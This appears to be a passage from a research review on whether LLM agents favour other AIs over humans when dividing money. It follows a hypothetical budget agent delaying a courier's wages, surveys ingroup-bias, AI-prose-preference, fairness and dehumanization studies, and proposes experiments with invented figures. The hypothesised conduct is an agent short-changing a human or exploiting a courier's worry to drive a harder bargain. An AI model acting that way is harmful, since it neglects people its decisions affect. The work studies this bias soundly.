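|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | 2.84 | 6.95 |

For pairs from the same group, the averages were between 6.5 and 7.1 in both settings. Only the mixed pairs in the all-agent setting differed significantly from that baseline. In the equal-penalty matrix, their average choice of 4.17 gave the ingroup member about 15 points and the outsider about 9. When the outsider was human, each member received about 12.

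The difference also grew over the trials, as favouritism increased in the all-agent setting while choices in the human setting converged. Swapping the two rows of the equal-penalty matrix reversed the agents' column preferences, as expected if they were responding to the groups rather than to column position.

Unlike the invented matrix, these matrices can't separate helping the ingroup from hurting the outgroup, because the column that gives the ingroup member the most is always the worst for the outsider. In the half-penalty matrix, the middle column takes two points from each recipient, for a total of −4. Column 1 gives one recipient 19 points and takes 14 from the other, for a total of 5, and column 13 does the same with the recipients reversed. An agent that wanted the largest total would therefore have to pick column 1 or column 13, and could use the group label to choose between them.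 Some of the very strong favouritism in this family may come from such tie-breaking.

A more serious problem is that the agents may not have thought of their own group as AIs. The prompts gave each agent the role of a student in Group A or Group B and a profile describing a middle-school pupil. The published task prompt doesn't describe the other students as AIs, and one agent said it chose column 1 to support a classmate. The experiment therefore compares students who aren't identified as AI or human with people explicitly described as human. It shows that the word "human" can remove favouritism, but it's weak evidence that the agents had favoured their own group because its members were AIs.

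Wang and colleagues claim that the bias can return when agents doubt that the humans are real, but their evidence is narrower. When they planted false beliefs that no real people were involved, the bias against the supposedly human group returned. None of their conditions left an agent simply unsure, for example by listing a payee who might be a person or a company. An unsure model, unlike one with reason to believe that no people are involved, might cautiously treat every doubtful payee as a person.

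Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, explicitly labelled participants as AIs or humans, but measured agreement rather than allocation. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When the participants were unlabelled, the models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one in 13.3% of cases. This rose to 17.4% when the prompt described the model and the other seven as AI assistants. When the seven were labelled as humans, the rate was 11.8%, which did not differ significantly from the unlabelled case. When they were an arbitrary outgroup, it was 4.2%.

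The models gave extra weight to other AIs but did not discount humans as they discounted an ordinary outgroup. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may protect human opinions, or that the models already assumed the unlabelled participants were human. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, as deployed agents commonly do. The pattern fits Wang and colleagues' finding that humans are an unusual outgroup. It also raises the possibility that a human can lose out because models favour AIs, even if they don't penalise the human. Wang and colleagues could not have detected this with their matrices.

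### Free points and costly points

In Tajfel's experiments, the allocators divide points that they cannot keep. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether this matters for language models. Eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, and each divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version the agent could keep none of the points, and in the other it could keep as many as it liked. Chen ran both versions on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

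When agents could award points without giving anything up, a group label alone had a large effect on most of the models. GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly all the points to its own group. When agents had to give something up to award points, the effect shrank in all 12 OpenAI models that had shown a large one, from a median of about six points to about two. In GPT-4o mini, the model that Wang and colleagues used, it fell from 2.7 to 1.5 points.

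Part of that drop occurs because agents that keep points have fewer to divide. Without shared history, most agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, and an agent that keeps seven can't create a gap of more than three. But the wording of the free version also encouraged favouritism. Deleting only the sentence that told agents they would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter. Wang and colleagues' prompt contains a similar sentence. Chen reads the free version as an invitation to act out group membership.

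Even on that reading, the result is still relevant to the courier. A budget agent keeps none of the company's cash, so its position is more like the version where the model's own points aren't at stake than the one where they are. If a label alone sways a model in that version, it might also sway a model that decides whose invoice to pay.

The newest models in the experiment, however, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost exactly in half in both versions. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies after ten rounds of play. This is the best evidence that the favouritism Wang and colleagues found doesn't extend to current models in the same simple form. It is weaker evidence about real decisions, because the recipients in these games had no needs that could justify an uneven split. Real decisions also don't always allow an even split, for example when a company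 can pay only one of two invoices this week.

In many cases, the agents' choices depended more on what they had seen others do than on the label. After ten rounds in which each group favoured itself, favouritism in the costly version rose by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. Favouritism fell to about zero when the invented history showed members of the agent's group treating both sides equally, and reversed when it showed them favouring the other side. Even Astra responded strongly to an invented history of polarized groups.

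These groups contained only agents, but the result suggests that a human courier could lose out for reasons unrelated to how an agent views humans. If the payment log shows that previous agents always paid software suppliers first and couriers last, a new agent may do the same.

### Compliments for the ingroup

In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) followed small favours over a much longer period. Twenty agents interacted for 500 turns. On each turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and could compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, criticize it or gossip about someone else. Half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and the other half to Tilon. Lee ran 20 simulations in each of three conditions for six model families, all with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

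Neither group contained humans, and the prompt called everyone a "participant", so the study shows how models respond to a group label, not to people.

All six models favoured partners from their own group when the prompt showed the groups, but none did when it hid the partner's group. Qwen3 had the strongest preference. It chose to compliment partners from its own group 14.6 percentage points more often than partners from the other group, and to cooperate with them 15.8 points more often. It gave partners from the other group neutral responses 30.1 points more often. In one pair of consecutive turns, the same agent trusted two partners equally, but complimented the one from its own group and only greeted the other. Every model still showed a preference when the prompt mentioned the groups only twice per turn, although it was weaker than when the labels also appeared throughout the list of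 participants.

Each agent had a trust score for every other agent, which started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and rose after a compliment or cooperation. By the end, agents trusted their own group more by 0.014 to 0.100 points, depending on the model, and the gap was still growing. The size of the gap depends heavily on the simulation, because Lee set the rules that turn each action into trust. Lee also showed the scores to the agents, so early favours encouraged later ones. The differences in how often agents chose each action are a more direct measure of the models.

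The third condition tested scarcity by letting each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. Favouritism did not increase significantly in any model, and the average fell in all six. This is weak evidence against the idea that a shortage of money would by itself make a budget agent treat outsiders worse, because a limit on friendly actions only loosely resembles running out of money.

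The bias would be easy to miss. Criticism and gossip did not become more common when the labels appeared, so a log of the agents' actions would look harmless. Only a record of who received each action showed the preference. The same could happen with payments. If an agent approves 90% of invoices on time, that figure doesn't show whether couriers sent most of the other 10%. Lee leaves open whether larger commercial models behave this way, and the even splits that Chen observed suggest that some may not.

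### A preference for AI prose

Models can also disadvantage humans when the prompt doesn't mention groups. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025; first version posted in 2024) gave language models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The model had to recommend one product to buy, one paper for a literature review or one film to purchase. It saw every pair in both orders, and the prompt never said who wrote each description.

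GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B both wrote the descriptions and made the choices. As a check on whether the model-written descriptions were simply better, 13 research assistants chose from some of the same pairs without knowing who wrote each description. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model-written description.

| Item | Description by | People | Models |
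|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap between models' and people's preference for AI-written text is largest for products. People usually preferred what a human seller had written, while models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's version. For papers, people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so some of the models' preference may reflect quality. There was no gap for films described by GPT-3.5. Only six human assistants judged each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call the human comparison preliminary.

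A model can favor AI-written text without judging anyone's mind, simply because it prefers a style that is more common among AI authors. A courier who types a hurried message about a late payment could lose to a supplier whose AI agent wrote a polished reminder, even if the model attributes rich feelings to couriers and none to suppliers' software. The courier could remove the disadvantage by having a chatbot rewrite the message. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a "gate tax", which would fall on everyone who has to pay for a good model to be considered fairly. The preference would have no effect where the courier appears only as a row in a table.

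Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found no clear evidence that models recognize and favor their own writing. Żatuchin recomputed the results from 21,828 choices after removing two effects unrelated to self-preference: some models write descriptions that all models tend to choose, and some models choose AI text more often whoever wrote it. The remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The data make an average preference of more than about four points unlikely.

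Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. But the analysis uses public data, and its finding that the five models have similar preferences is plausible. This is evidence against each model favouring its own output. It doesn't rule out a broader preference for AIs as a class, because a model that favoured all AI authors would produce the same pattern as one that only preferred their prose style. Separating the two explanations requires a label that contradicts the style, such as a polished description labelled as human-written.

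The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and no published study appears to have repeated the product choices with current ones. Later research on related tasks finds the same tendency. According to *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), models that grade summaries prefer machine-written summaries, even those written by other models, to human ones, and the preference is stronger when the two summaries share less wording. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people found unlabelled human and AI stories largely indistinguishable in quality, with significant differences on only two of 11 qualities. A language model's ratings differed on all 11, strongly in favour of the AI stories, and it gave every AI story a perfect score on several qualities.

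Both studies concern the quality of text, which graders should judge partly on style. They show that the preference for AI prose has persisted in newer research, but not that it would still determine which seller a current model gives the money to.

### How fair is fair enough?

An even split is only one idea of fairness, and models may not share people's sense of what is acceptable. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 150 people on the same questions. Typically, four pirates have found a treasure of ten items. The participant learns how much each item is worth to them and which items they will receive, then says whether the share is acceptable. In one example, the treasure is worth $236 to the participant, who gets a trophy and a jacket together worth $73. An equal quarter would be $59, so the share passes a common test of fairness called proportionality.

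A proportional division may still fail a stricter test, envy-freeness, which requires that nobody would rather have someone else's share. If another pirate's items were worth $90 to the participant, the $73 share would be proportional but not envy-free. Objects that can't be split are often impossible to divide perfectly fairly, so there are also looser standards. One allows envy if removing a single item from the other person's share would eliminate it.

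Models and people ranked these standards in much the same order, but most models were stricter. These models nearly always accepted envy-free divisions and seldom accepted ones that met only the looser standards, which people accepted about half the time. People judged their own share acceptable in 73% of cases, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6 Terra. More advanced models did not match people's answers more closely. Terra's answers matched those of its human counterparts 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model.

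When participants knew what each share was worth to everyone, all the models took more than 80% of the available swaps that left neither side worse off, while people took fewer than half. But a substantial share of people sometimes made a swap that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off, which most models never did. The results were broadly similar when the pirates became siblings or refugees and the treasure became disaster relief.

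The wording of the question also affected which standard the models used. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When the question was whether a share was acceptable, the reasoning often compared it with an equal share or with what others had. It mostly focused on the model's own gain when the question was whether the model wanted to swap, unless the division was envy-free. A budget agent might likewise apply one standard when deciding whether the courier's delay is acceptable and another when choosing which creditor should wait.

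A model that is strict about fairness in what it receives doesn't reliably divide things fairly between others, so that strictness may not protect the courier. GPT-5.6 Terra rejected most shares as a pirate, but in Chen's experiment it gave almost all the free points to its own group. A pirate judges the share it is offered, while an allocator decides what others get. Han and colleagues also left out need and merit, which are the courier's strongest claims. A rule that treats everyone alike would ignore the fact that the courier's rent is due on Friday. They also didn't compare human recipients with AI ones.

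### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested the courier's case directly. A direct test would have a model divide money between a human and an AI with equal need, at a real cost to the human, and vary whether the prompt states, implies or omits which is which. The model would need to do this both as an assistant and as an agent among other agents, because the question is whether the second role changes the division.

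Equal need is the hardest part to arrange, because an AI has no rent to pay. The closest match is probably a need that both can have, such as €60 by Friday to renew a licence that each needs to take the next job. Even then, an equal split isn't obviously right, because the human may be distressed by losing a job, which could be a good reason for a model to give the human more. The informative result is therefore how much the split changes when the model changes roles, rather than its distance from 50:50.

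For the cost to be real, actual people must receive what the model allocates to them. Researchers could pay every participant a guaranteed wage and let the model divide only a bonus, so that nobody loses ordinary pay because of the experiment. They could then truthfully tell the model that a person will lose money. This matters because models may be more generous with imaginary points. Chen cites several studies in which models playing hypothetical games gave away far more than people do.

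The recipients' identity should appear in three ways. In the stated condition, the prompt calls one recipient a human and the other an AI. In the implied condition, it shows only a message from each, and the human's mentions a landlord or a sick child. In the absent condition, the model sees two account numbers. Suppose that the model divides a bonus of €100 and gives the human the following average amounts. (All the numbers are invented.)

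| Identity of the recipients | As an assistant | As one of four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | €54 | €53 |
| Implied | €52 | €43 |
| Absent | €50 | €50 |

When the model acts as an agent, it gives the human €1 less if the prompt says who is human and €9 less if the model has to work it out. This would suggest that the word "human" protects a person's share better than signs of a human life do. If recipients are identified only by account number, the model should split the money evenly, and an uneven split would mean that something else in the records reveals who is human. Letting the model leave money in the company's account in this condition would also show whether agents give less to anonymous recipients in general.

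The human's €9 loss could still be due to writing style. Messages from people and AIs differ in style as well as content, and an agent may respond to polished writing more than an assistant does. To check this, a language model could rewrite half of the human messages, and people could rewrite half of the AI ones, without changing any facts. Style would explain the loss if it occurred only when the message was in a person's own words, but not if it stayed the same after the rewriting.

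## Whether seeing less mind leads to worse treatment

Suppose that rewriting the messages made no difference, and that a model really did give people €9 less when it acted as an agent. The cause could still be the team's spending target, or a habit learned from text about budget meetings. To blame a reduced view of the courier's mind, one needs an argument with three premises:

1. Agent framing lowers how much mind a model attributes to humans.
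2. The less mind a model attributes to someone, the less moral concern it shows them.
3. The less moral concern a model shows someone, the less it gives them when it divides resources.

"Concern" here means how much a person's interests count in a decision, and a model can show it without caring about anyone. No published study appears to have tested whether agent framing makes models attribute less mind to humans. The other two premises have some evidence, mostly from studies of people.

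The premises also have to be about the same capacities. If agent framing lowered a model's ratings of couriers' nostalgia, but its concern for them depended on how much pain it thought they could feel, the argument would fail even though each premise was true of a different capacity. Attribution also can't affect how a model divides points unless the model has some discretion. The newest models in Chen's experiment split points almost exactly in half, and a model that always does so will give the courier half however little feeling it attributes to couriers.

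### Help after a hurricane

Two weeks after Hurricane Katrina struck the southern United States in 2005, experimenters at a New Jersey train station offered commuters $2 to complete a survey and post it back. In *Aid in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, Cuddy, Rock and Norton (2007) analysed replies from 62 White and 29 Black or Latino participants. Each had read a story about a mother searching for her two-year-old son. She was named either Tanesha Johnson, to suggest that she was Black, or Amanda Johnson, to suggest that she was White. Participants rated how strongly she was feeling seven secondary emotions, such as grief, mourning and remorse, and seven primary ones, such as pain, fear and panic.

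Participants attributed weaker secondary emotions to a mother from the other group than to one from their own, but attributed similar primary emotions to both. Most of the difference came from Black and Latino participants. White participants rated the two mothers almost alike. Cuddy and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage of racism may have made them cautious.

Eighty participants had not yet volunteered for the relief effort. Among those who read about a mother from the other group, participants who attributed stronger secondary emotions to her were more likely to say they would volunteer. The primary emotions they attributed to her did not predict this, and neither kind of emotion predicted it when the mother belonged to the participant's own group.

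This is close to the evidence the argument needs, because it connects ratings of one person's feelings with a decision to give up time. But the evidence is weak. Fewer than 20 of the 80 participants said they would volunteer, and some of those might not have turned up. Of those who read about the other group, 17% said they would volunteer, compared with 25% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had already decided to help may also have read more grief into the story. And apart from resentment, none of the seven secondary emotions is unkind, so a participant who warmed to the mother could have scored higher on both measures.

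Andrighetto and colleagues examined whether likening another group to animals or machines reduces help for that group beyond the effect of other known biases. Vaes and colleagues cite the study as evidence that dehumanization predicts helping even after accounting for how favourably people judge the group.

### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

The link between attributed mind and treatment seems to depend on why someone does harm. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) distinguish two motives. In instrumental violence, the perpetrator has no particular wish to hurt the victim but knowingly does so to get something else. In moral violence, the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves to be hurt. They define dehumanization as seeing less mind in someone and measure it with questions about agency, experience, love and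 compassion, and anger and hatred.

| Measure | Harm for gain | Harm as punishment or in war |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of perceived mind with approval of a practice | −0.39 (sweatshops, animal experiments) | −0.01 (executing murderers, killing enemy soldiers) |
| Correlation of perceived mind with approval of drone strikes | −0.34 (strikes that kill civilians) | 0.11 (strikes that kill terrorists) |
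| Willingness to break a stranger's thumb (1–7), bare description against humanizing one | 4.64 against 3.90 | 4.04 against 4.13 |

The correlations come from surveys. In the sweatshop survey, people who approved more of how workers and laboratory animals were treated also thought they were less capable of anger and hatred. Dislike alone should have produced the opposite result, since people readily attribute hatred to those they dislike. But the survey combined workers with animals, so some of the correlation may reflect views of animals.

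In the thumb experiment, which is the causal test, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man, while others read that he was John, aged 29, with brown hair and brown eyes, "ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure". The mixture of good and bad traits was meant to make John seem more human without making him seem nicer. The description made people less willing to hurt him for money but had no clear effect on their willingness to hurt him as punishment.

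The contrast between the motives was only marginally significant (p = 0.086), so the experiment is better evidence that dehumanization makes it easier to harm people for gain than that it has no effect on punishment. FORRT's *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study, from 2024, and classes it as successful.

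John also had a name, an age and a face, which the person described only as a "man" lacked. Cuddy and colleagues point out that people give more to a single identified victim than to a group, so identification may explain part of the result. That makes the result harder to interpret but just as relevant, because a ledger that lists couriers as account numbers leaves out the same details. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* comes closer to isolating experience. It reports that seeing more capacity for experience in animals reduced people's intentions to harm them for gain, and that this effect was distinct from the effect of seeing animals as more human-like.

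Dividing a budget is much more like harm for gain than like punishment. The agent is trying to end the month with money in the bank, and the courier's distress doesn't help it do that. If there were enough cash for everyone, it would have no reason to delay the wages. Rai and colleagues extend their account to neglect, arguing that dehumanization makes people indifferent to someone's suffering, which lets them refuse to help that person or sacrifice them for the greater good.

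Some decisions about couriers, however, are punishments. An agent that cancels a bonus because a courier lost three parcels is judging what the courier deserves. Seeing less mind in the courier might then make no difference, or might even protect them, because people see more reason to punish those to whom they attribute more agency. A study of agents should therefore use invoices that don't mention misconduct.

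### Cruelty that depends on seeing a mind

Critics of dehumanization research argue that much cruelty requires the perpetrator to see a mind in the victim. Enock and colleagues summarize this argument, which the philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom, among others, have made. Nazi propaganda called Jews treacherous and criminally minded, which people don't normally call animals. Perpetrators also humiliate their victims and stage show trials, which would be pointless if the victims couldn't understand what was happening. Rai and colleagues cite Manne's discussion of Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in California in 2014. He described it as punishment for women who had ignored him, and he was enraged because they could choose to do so.

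The objection also applies to some harm done for gain. Suppose a budget agent offers the courier half the money today in exchange for giving up the rest. Someone frightened about rent is most likely to accept, so an agent that attributed more worry to the courier could use that worry to drive a harder bargain.

One reply is to claim only that seeing less mind produces indifference, not hatred, as Rai and colleagues do. They agree that moral violence needs a victim who can suffer and understand why, and they found that people who imagined punishing a sleeping stranger attributed more mind to him than people who imagined no punishment. Vaes and colleagues add that dehumanization comes in degrees. An observer can recognize a human mind and still underrate some of its capacities, for example by seeing a group as cunning but barely able to feel pain.

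If cruelty can go with either more or less attributed mind, as the second reply allows, the theory predicts very little unless its defenders specify in advance which capacity matters and in which situation. The historical evidence doesn't settle the matter either. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, acknowledges a "dearth of empirical evidence" connecting dehumanization with ethnic cleansing and genocide. The narrower claim is enough for the courier, because the concern there is neglect. The hard bargain remains an exception, so researchers shouldn't assume that higher ratings of worry always go with better treatment.

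### Models and the capable chimpanzee

The best evidence that capacities affect models' choices comes from a study of moral dilemmas involving animals. The seven models in *Speciesism in AI* nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. In another set of dilemmas, a human and a chimpanzee were dying of the same disease, and there was medicine for only one. The prompts varied whether each had high or low cognitive capacity but kept their capacity to suffer constant. The study compared the models' answers with those of 296 Americans.

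| Who needs the medicine | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| A human and an equally capable chimpanzee | No preference (all seven) | Human |
| A human and a more capable chimpanzee | Chimpanzee (five), no preference (two) | Human |
| A human and a less capable chimpanzee | Human (six), no preference (one) | Human |
| Two humans, one more capable | The more capable one (nearly all) | Slight preference for the more capable one |

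The equal treatment of an equally capable chimpanzee supports the study's suggestion that assumed capacities explain the preference for humans. In the last row, nearly all the models favoured the more capable of two people, and did so more strongly than people did. If agent framing made a model see a courier as less capable, the model could favour even other humans over the courier.

That result does not establish the argument's premises. The prompt told the models how capable each patient was, so the experiment shows how they use a stated capacity, not whether their own attributions have the same effect. It also varied the capacity to think, not the capacity to suffer, although suffering is more relevant to a late payment. Cognitive capacity was also the only difference between two patients of the same species, and *Speciesism in AI* warns that models might give similar weight to a morally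 irrelevant trait if the prompt drew attention to it. Repeating the dilemmas with capacity to suffer, and again with a trait like eye colour, would address the last two problems. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

### Trusting the expert, betting on the algorithm

Even if capacities affect choices, a model's ratings may not reliably predict what it will choose. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) compared models' ratings and choices in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

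The models then had to bet $100 on one of the two. In the heart disease task, the prompt listed ten predictions by a cardiologist, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half the trials, but the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and in up to 70% of trials. When the human was better, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time. The larger models made this mistake much less often. When both options were algorithms, the models as a group had no consistent preference, so the word "algorithm" or the human's job title probably caused the bias.

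Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The models' average trust in experts and algorithms was now about equal, although they rated the algorithm higher more often than the human. Their bets were much more accurate, and the remaining bias towards algorithms was only borderline significant (p = 0.06). The models now favoured the human more often in their bets than in their ratings, the reverse of the earlier mismatch.

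So the 2024 result doesn't describe current models. Because the gap between ratings and choices changed direction within two years, researchers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment and have to measure both in the model they are studying.

The tests measure trust in someone's predictions, which is different from attributing a mind to them. They also compare overall levels, while the argument about the courier concerns changes. A model could always bet on algorithms more than its ratings suggest and still bet on them less whenever its trust in humans rose. To find out whether lower attribution leads to lower pay, researchers need to check whether pay falls when attribution falls.

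### Splitting the effect into two paths

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. Here the framing is the cause, the allocation is the outcome, and attributed mind is the possible mediator:

total effect = direct effect + (framing's effect on attribution × attribution's effect on allocation)

The product in brackets is the indirect effect. The direct effect covers every other route from the framing to the allocation, such as a spending target.

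All the numbers in this example are invented, and the first few come from the earlier examples. Moving a model from the assistant role to the agent role lowers its rating of how much a small slight can hurt the courier from 7.1 to 5.9, and lowers the courier's share of a €100 bonus from €52 to €43.

The remaining number is how much the bonus changes when the rating changes and the role stays the same. Suppose that, within each role, runs with a rating one point higher give the courier €2.50 more. The indirect effect is then −1.2 × €2.50 = −€3, and the direct effect is the remaining −€6:

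−€9 = −€6 + (−1.2 × €2.50)

If the agent had rated the courier's mind at 7.1, as the assistant did, it would have given about €46 instead of €43. That would recover a third of the loss, and the other two thirds would remain.

The indirect effect is uncertain because both numbers in the product are estimates. If their standard errors are 0.2 points and €1 per point, the standard error of the product is approximately:

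√(1.2² × 1² + 2.5² × 0.2²) = €1.30

The 95% interval for the indirect effect therefore runs from about −€5.50 to −€0.50. This would be evidence of some effect through attribution, but that effect could be trivial or more than half of the total.

The two paths can also cancel out, so an unchanged allocation does not rule out an effect of attributed mind. If the agent prompt included a reminder to be fair that added €3, and lower attribution took €3 away, the courier's bonus would not change. Prochazka (2024) found a similar pattern when reanalysing an experiment that presented immigrants in a humanizing way. The treatment seemed to improve attitudes by increasing empathic concern, but it also had a direct negative effect. The original study had rejected mediation because it found no total effect.

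The calculation also assumes that attribution has the same effect on giving in both roles. An assistant might give €2.50 more for each extra point, while an agent with a strict target might give the same amount regardless of the rating. Raising the agent's rating to 7.1 would then not change how much it gave, and researchers would have to report a separate slope for each role.

### When the calculation misleads

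Randomly assigning the prompt shows how the framing affects the rating and the bonus, but not how the rating affects the bonus, because the rating wasn't randomly assigned. Anything that affects both can create a correlation that looks like an effect of attribution.

The prompt itself is the most obvious candidate. Suppose that attribution has no influence on the bonus, and the agent prompt separately lowers the rating by 1.2 points and the bonus by €9. A researcher who pooled the two roles and drew a line through their averages would find €7.50 per point, and would attribute the entire loss to attributed mind. Comparing runs within the same role avoids this error, but not if the agent prompts differ in wording. In the following invented data, a stricter spending target lowers both numbers:

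| Agent prompt (invented data) | Average rating | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Mild target | 6.7 | €45 |
| Firm target | 5.9 | €43 |
| Strict target | 5.1 | €41 |

Across the three prompts, the bonus rises by €2.50 per point, as in the worked example. But if the rating and bonus were unrelated across repeated runs of each prompt, the target would explain the whole relationship. Researchers should use many wordings, but they also need to check whether the relationship holds within each one.

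Asking for the rating before the choice can change the choice. A model that has just rated a courier's capacity to suffer at 9 out of 10 may give more money to stay consistent with that answer. If the agent gives €43 when it only divides the bonus but €49 when it rates the courier first, asking for the rating has added €6. If the rating comes afterwards, the choice can change the rating. In another experiment by Rai and colleagues, people who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 then rated his mind at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 4.46 among those who imagined no harm. The prospect of profitable harm had lowered the rating, but a mediation analysis would have treated the lower rating as a cause of the harm.

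With language models, unlike with people, researchers can copy the conversation after the team of agents discusses the budget, then ask for the rating in one copy and the division in the other. Both answers reflect the same discussion, but neither can influence the other. Over many discussions, researchers can see whether those that lead to lower ratings also lead to smaller bonuses.

Copying doesn't remove the influence of sentiment. If one agent calls the courier a nuisance, both copies contain the remark, which may lead the model to give the courier a lower rating and less money. People's feelings about someone are often connected to how human they judge that person to be. In the three studies in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, participants who felt more disgust, anger or contempt towards offenders also dehumanized them more, with correlations between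 0.21 and 0.37.

To separate the effect of attributed mind from favouritism, a study could measure how much the model likes the courier and compare runs with similar liking. It could also ask the model to rate unkind emotions in the courier, such as contempt. Higher contempt ratings should go with a larger bonus if attributed mind drives the choice, and with a smaller one if favouritism does.

Controls cannot rule out every other factor that might connect the rating and the bonus. A more convincing test would change how much mind the model attributes to the courier. Researchers could try this by rewriting the courier's description, but a fuller description may also make the courier seem more likeable or more in need. Steering, which changes the model's activations but not the prompt, would be a stronger test if researchers can find where the model represents how much a person can feel.

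## Reading a model's view of human minds from its activations

To change how much feeling a model attributes to a person, researchers first have to find where the model represents that feeling. They can train a probe, compare average activations, or measure the distance between the model's representations of different beings. Nobody appears to have used these methods to compare how a model represents people when it acts as an assistant and when it acts as an agent, but there are results on related questions.

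### Probing for the partner label

At each layer, Llama-2-13B-Chat turns every piece of text into 5,120 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of "human" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w · h is the sum of each activation times its weight. Training chooses the weights and constant whose predictions best match known labels. Suppose a layer has only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.5. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the probability is 0.73. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a given list of activations lies along it.

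In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found such directions for a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several chatbots. Metzgar applied the same approach to the partner label in the 2,000 Llama conversations, training a separate probe for each of 41 layers on 1,600 conversations and testing it on the other 400. Each probe used the activations from just before Llama replied.

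The test set is essential because a linear probe with 5,120 weights and only 1,600 examples can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones.

| Probe accuracy on test conversations | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Partner label | 79.5% | 73.6% |
| Codeword control | 55.0% | 51.7% |

The partner probe beat chance at all 41 layers and the control probe at none, so the presence of the words "human" and "AI" alone can't explain the result. The average across layers is a fairer summary than the best layer, because the best of 41 results will look good partly by luck.

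The result is less informative than it may seem because the prompt identified Llama's partner. The conversations also differed in style by the time the probe read them, so the probe could have detected style rather than a representation of the partner. Using the same transcript under both labels would remove the difference in style. However, Metzgar found that shifting activations along the probe's direction changed how Llama wrote, so the direction is more than a trace of the prompt.

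A budget agent talks with other agents, and the courier is someone they mention. A probe for the courier therefore has to distinguish the courier from whoever is speaking. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) addresses a similar problem in four open models. In its training prompts, users described themselves and also mentioned someone different, such as a poor user with a rich neighbour, so a probe that responded to any mention of wealth would have failed. The same method would work with a worried courier and a calm supplier.

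Their results also show that when users mentioned only their occupation, the models' activations along the rich–poor direction correlated with actual hourly wages, at 0.70 in GPT-OSS 20B, 0.43 in Magistral and 0.40 in Qwen3. The word "courier" may therefore activate a representation of low income, and a probe meant to measure how much feeling a model attributes to couriers could partly be measuring that instead. To avoid this, the probe's training examples need to include poor and rich people with the same range of feelings.

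### Directions for concepts

A concept direction needs no trained classifier. Researchers collect activations for texts with and without some property, average each set, and subtract:

d = average activations with the property − average activations without it

They can then compare two directions, d and e, by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (d · e) ÷ (length of d × length of e)

The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 or −0.01. But real activations are not spread out randomly, and the directions for unrelated concepts can partly overlap. Comparing the cosine with those for control concepts is therefore more informative than comparing it with zero.

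Metzgar built directions for ten mental concepts, including emotions, intentions, attention and social cognition, using 40 prompts about humans and 40 matching prompts about AIs per concept. One pair contrasts a person taking a deep breath to calm down with an AI running a scheduled cooldown routine. A biological control contrasts cells that repair a wound with subroutines that repair a module, and another contrasts round and angular shapes.

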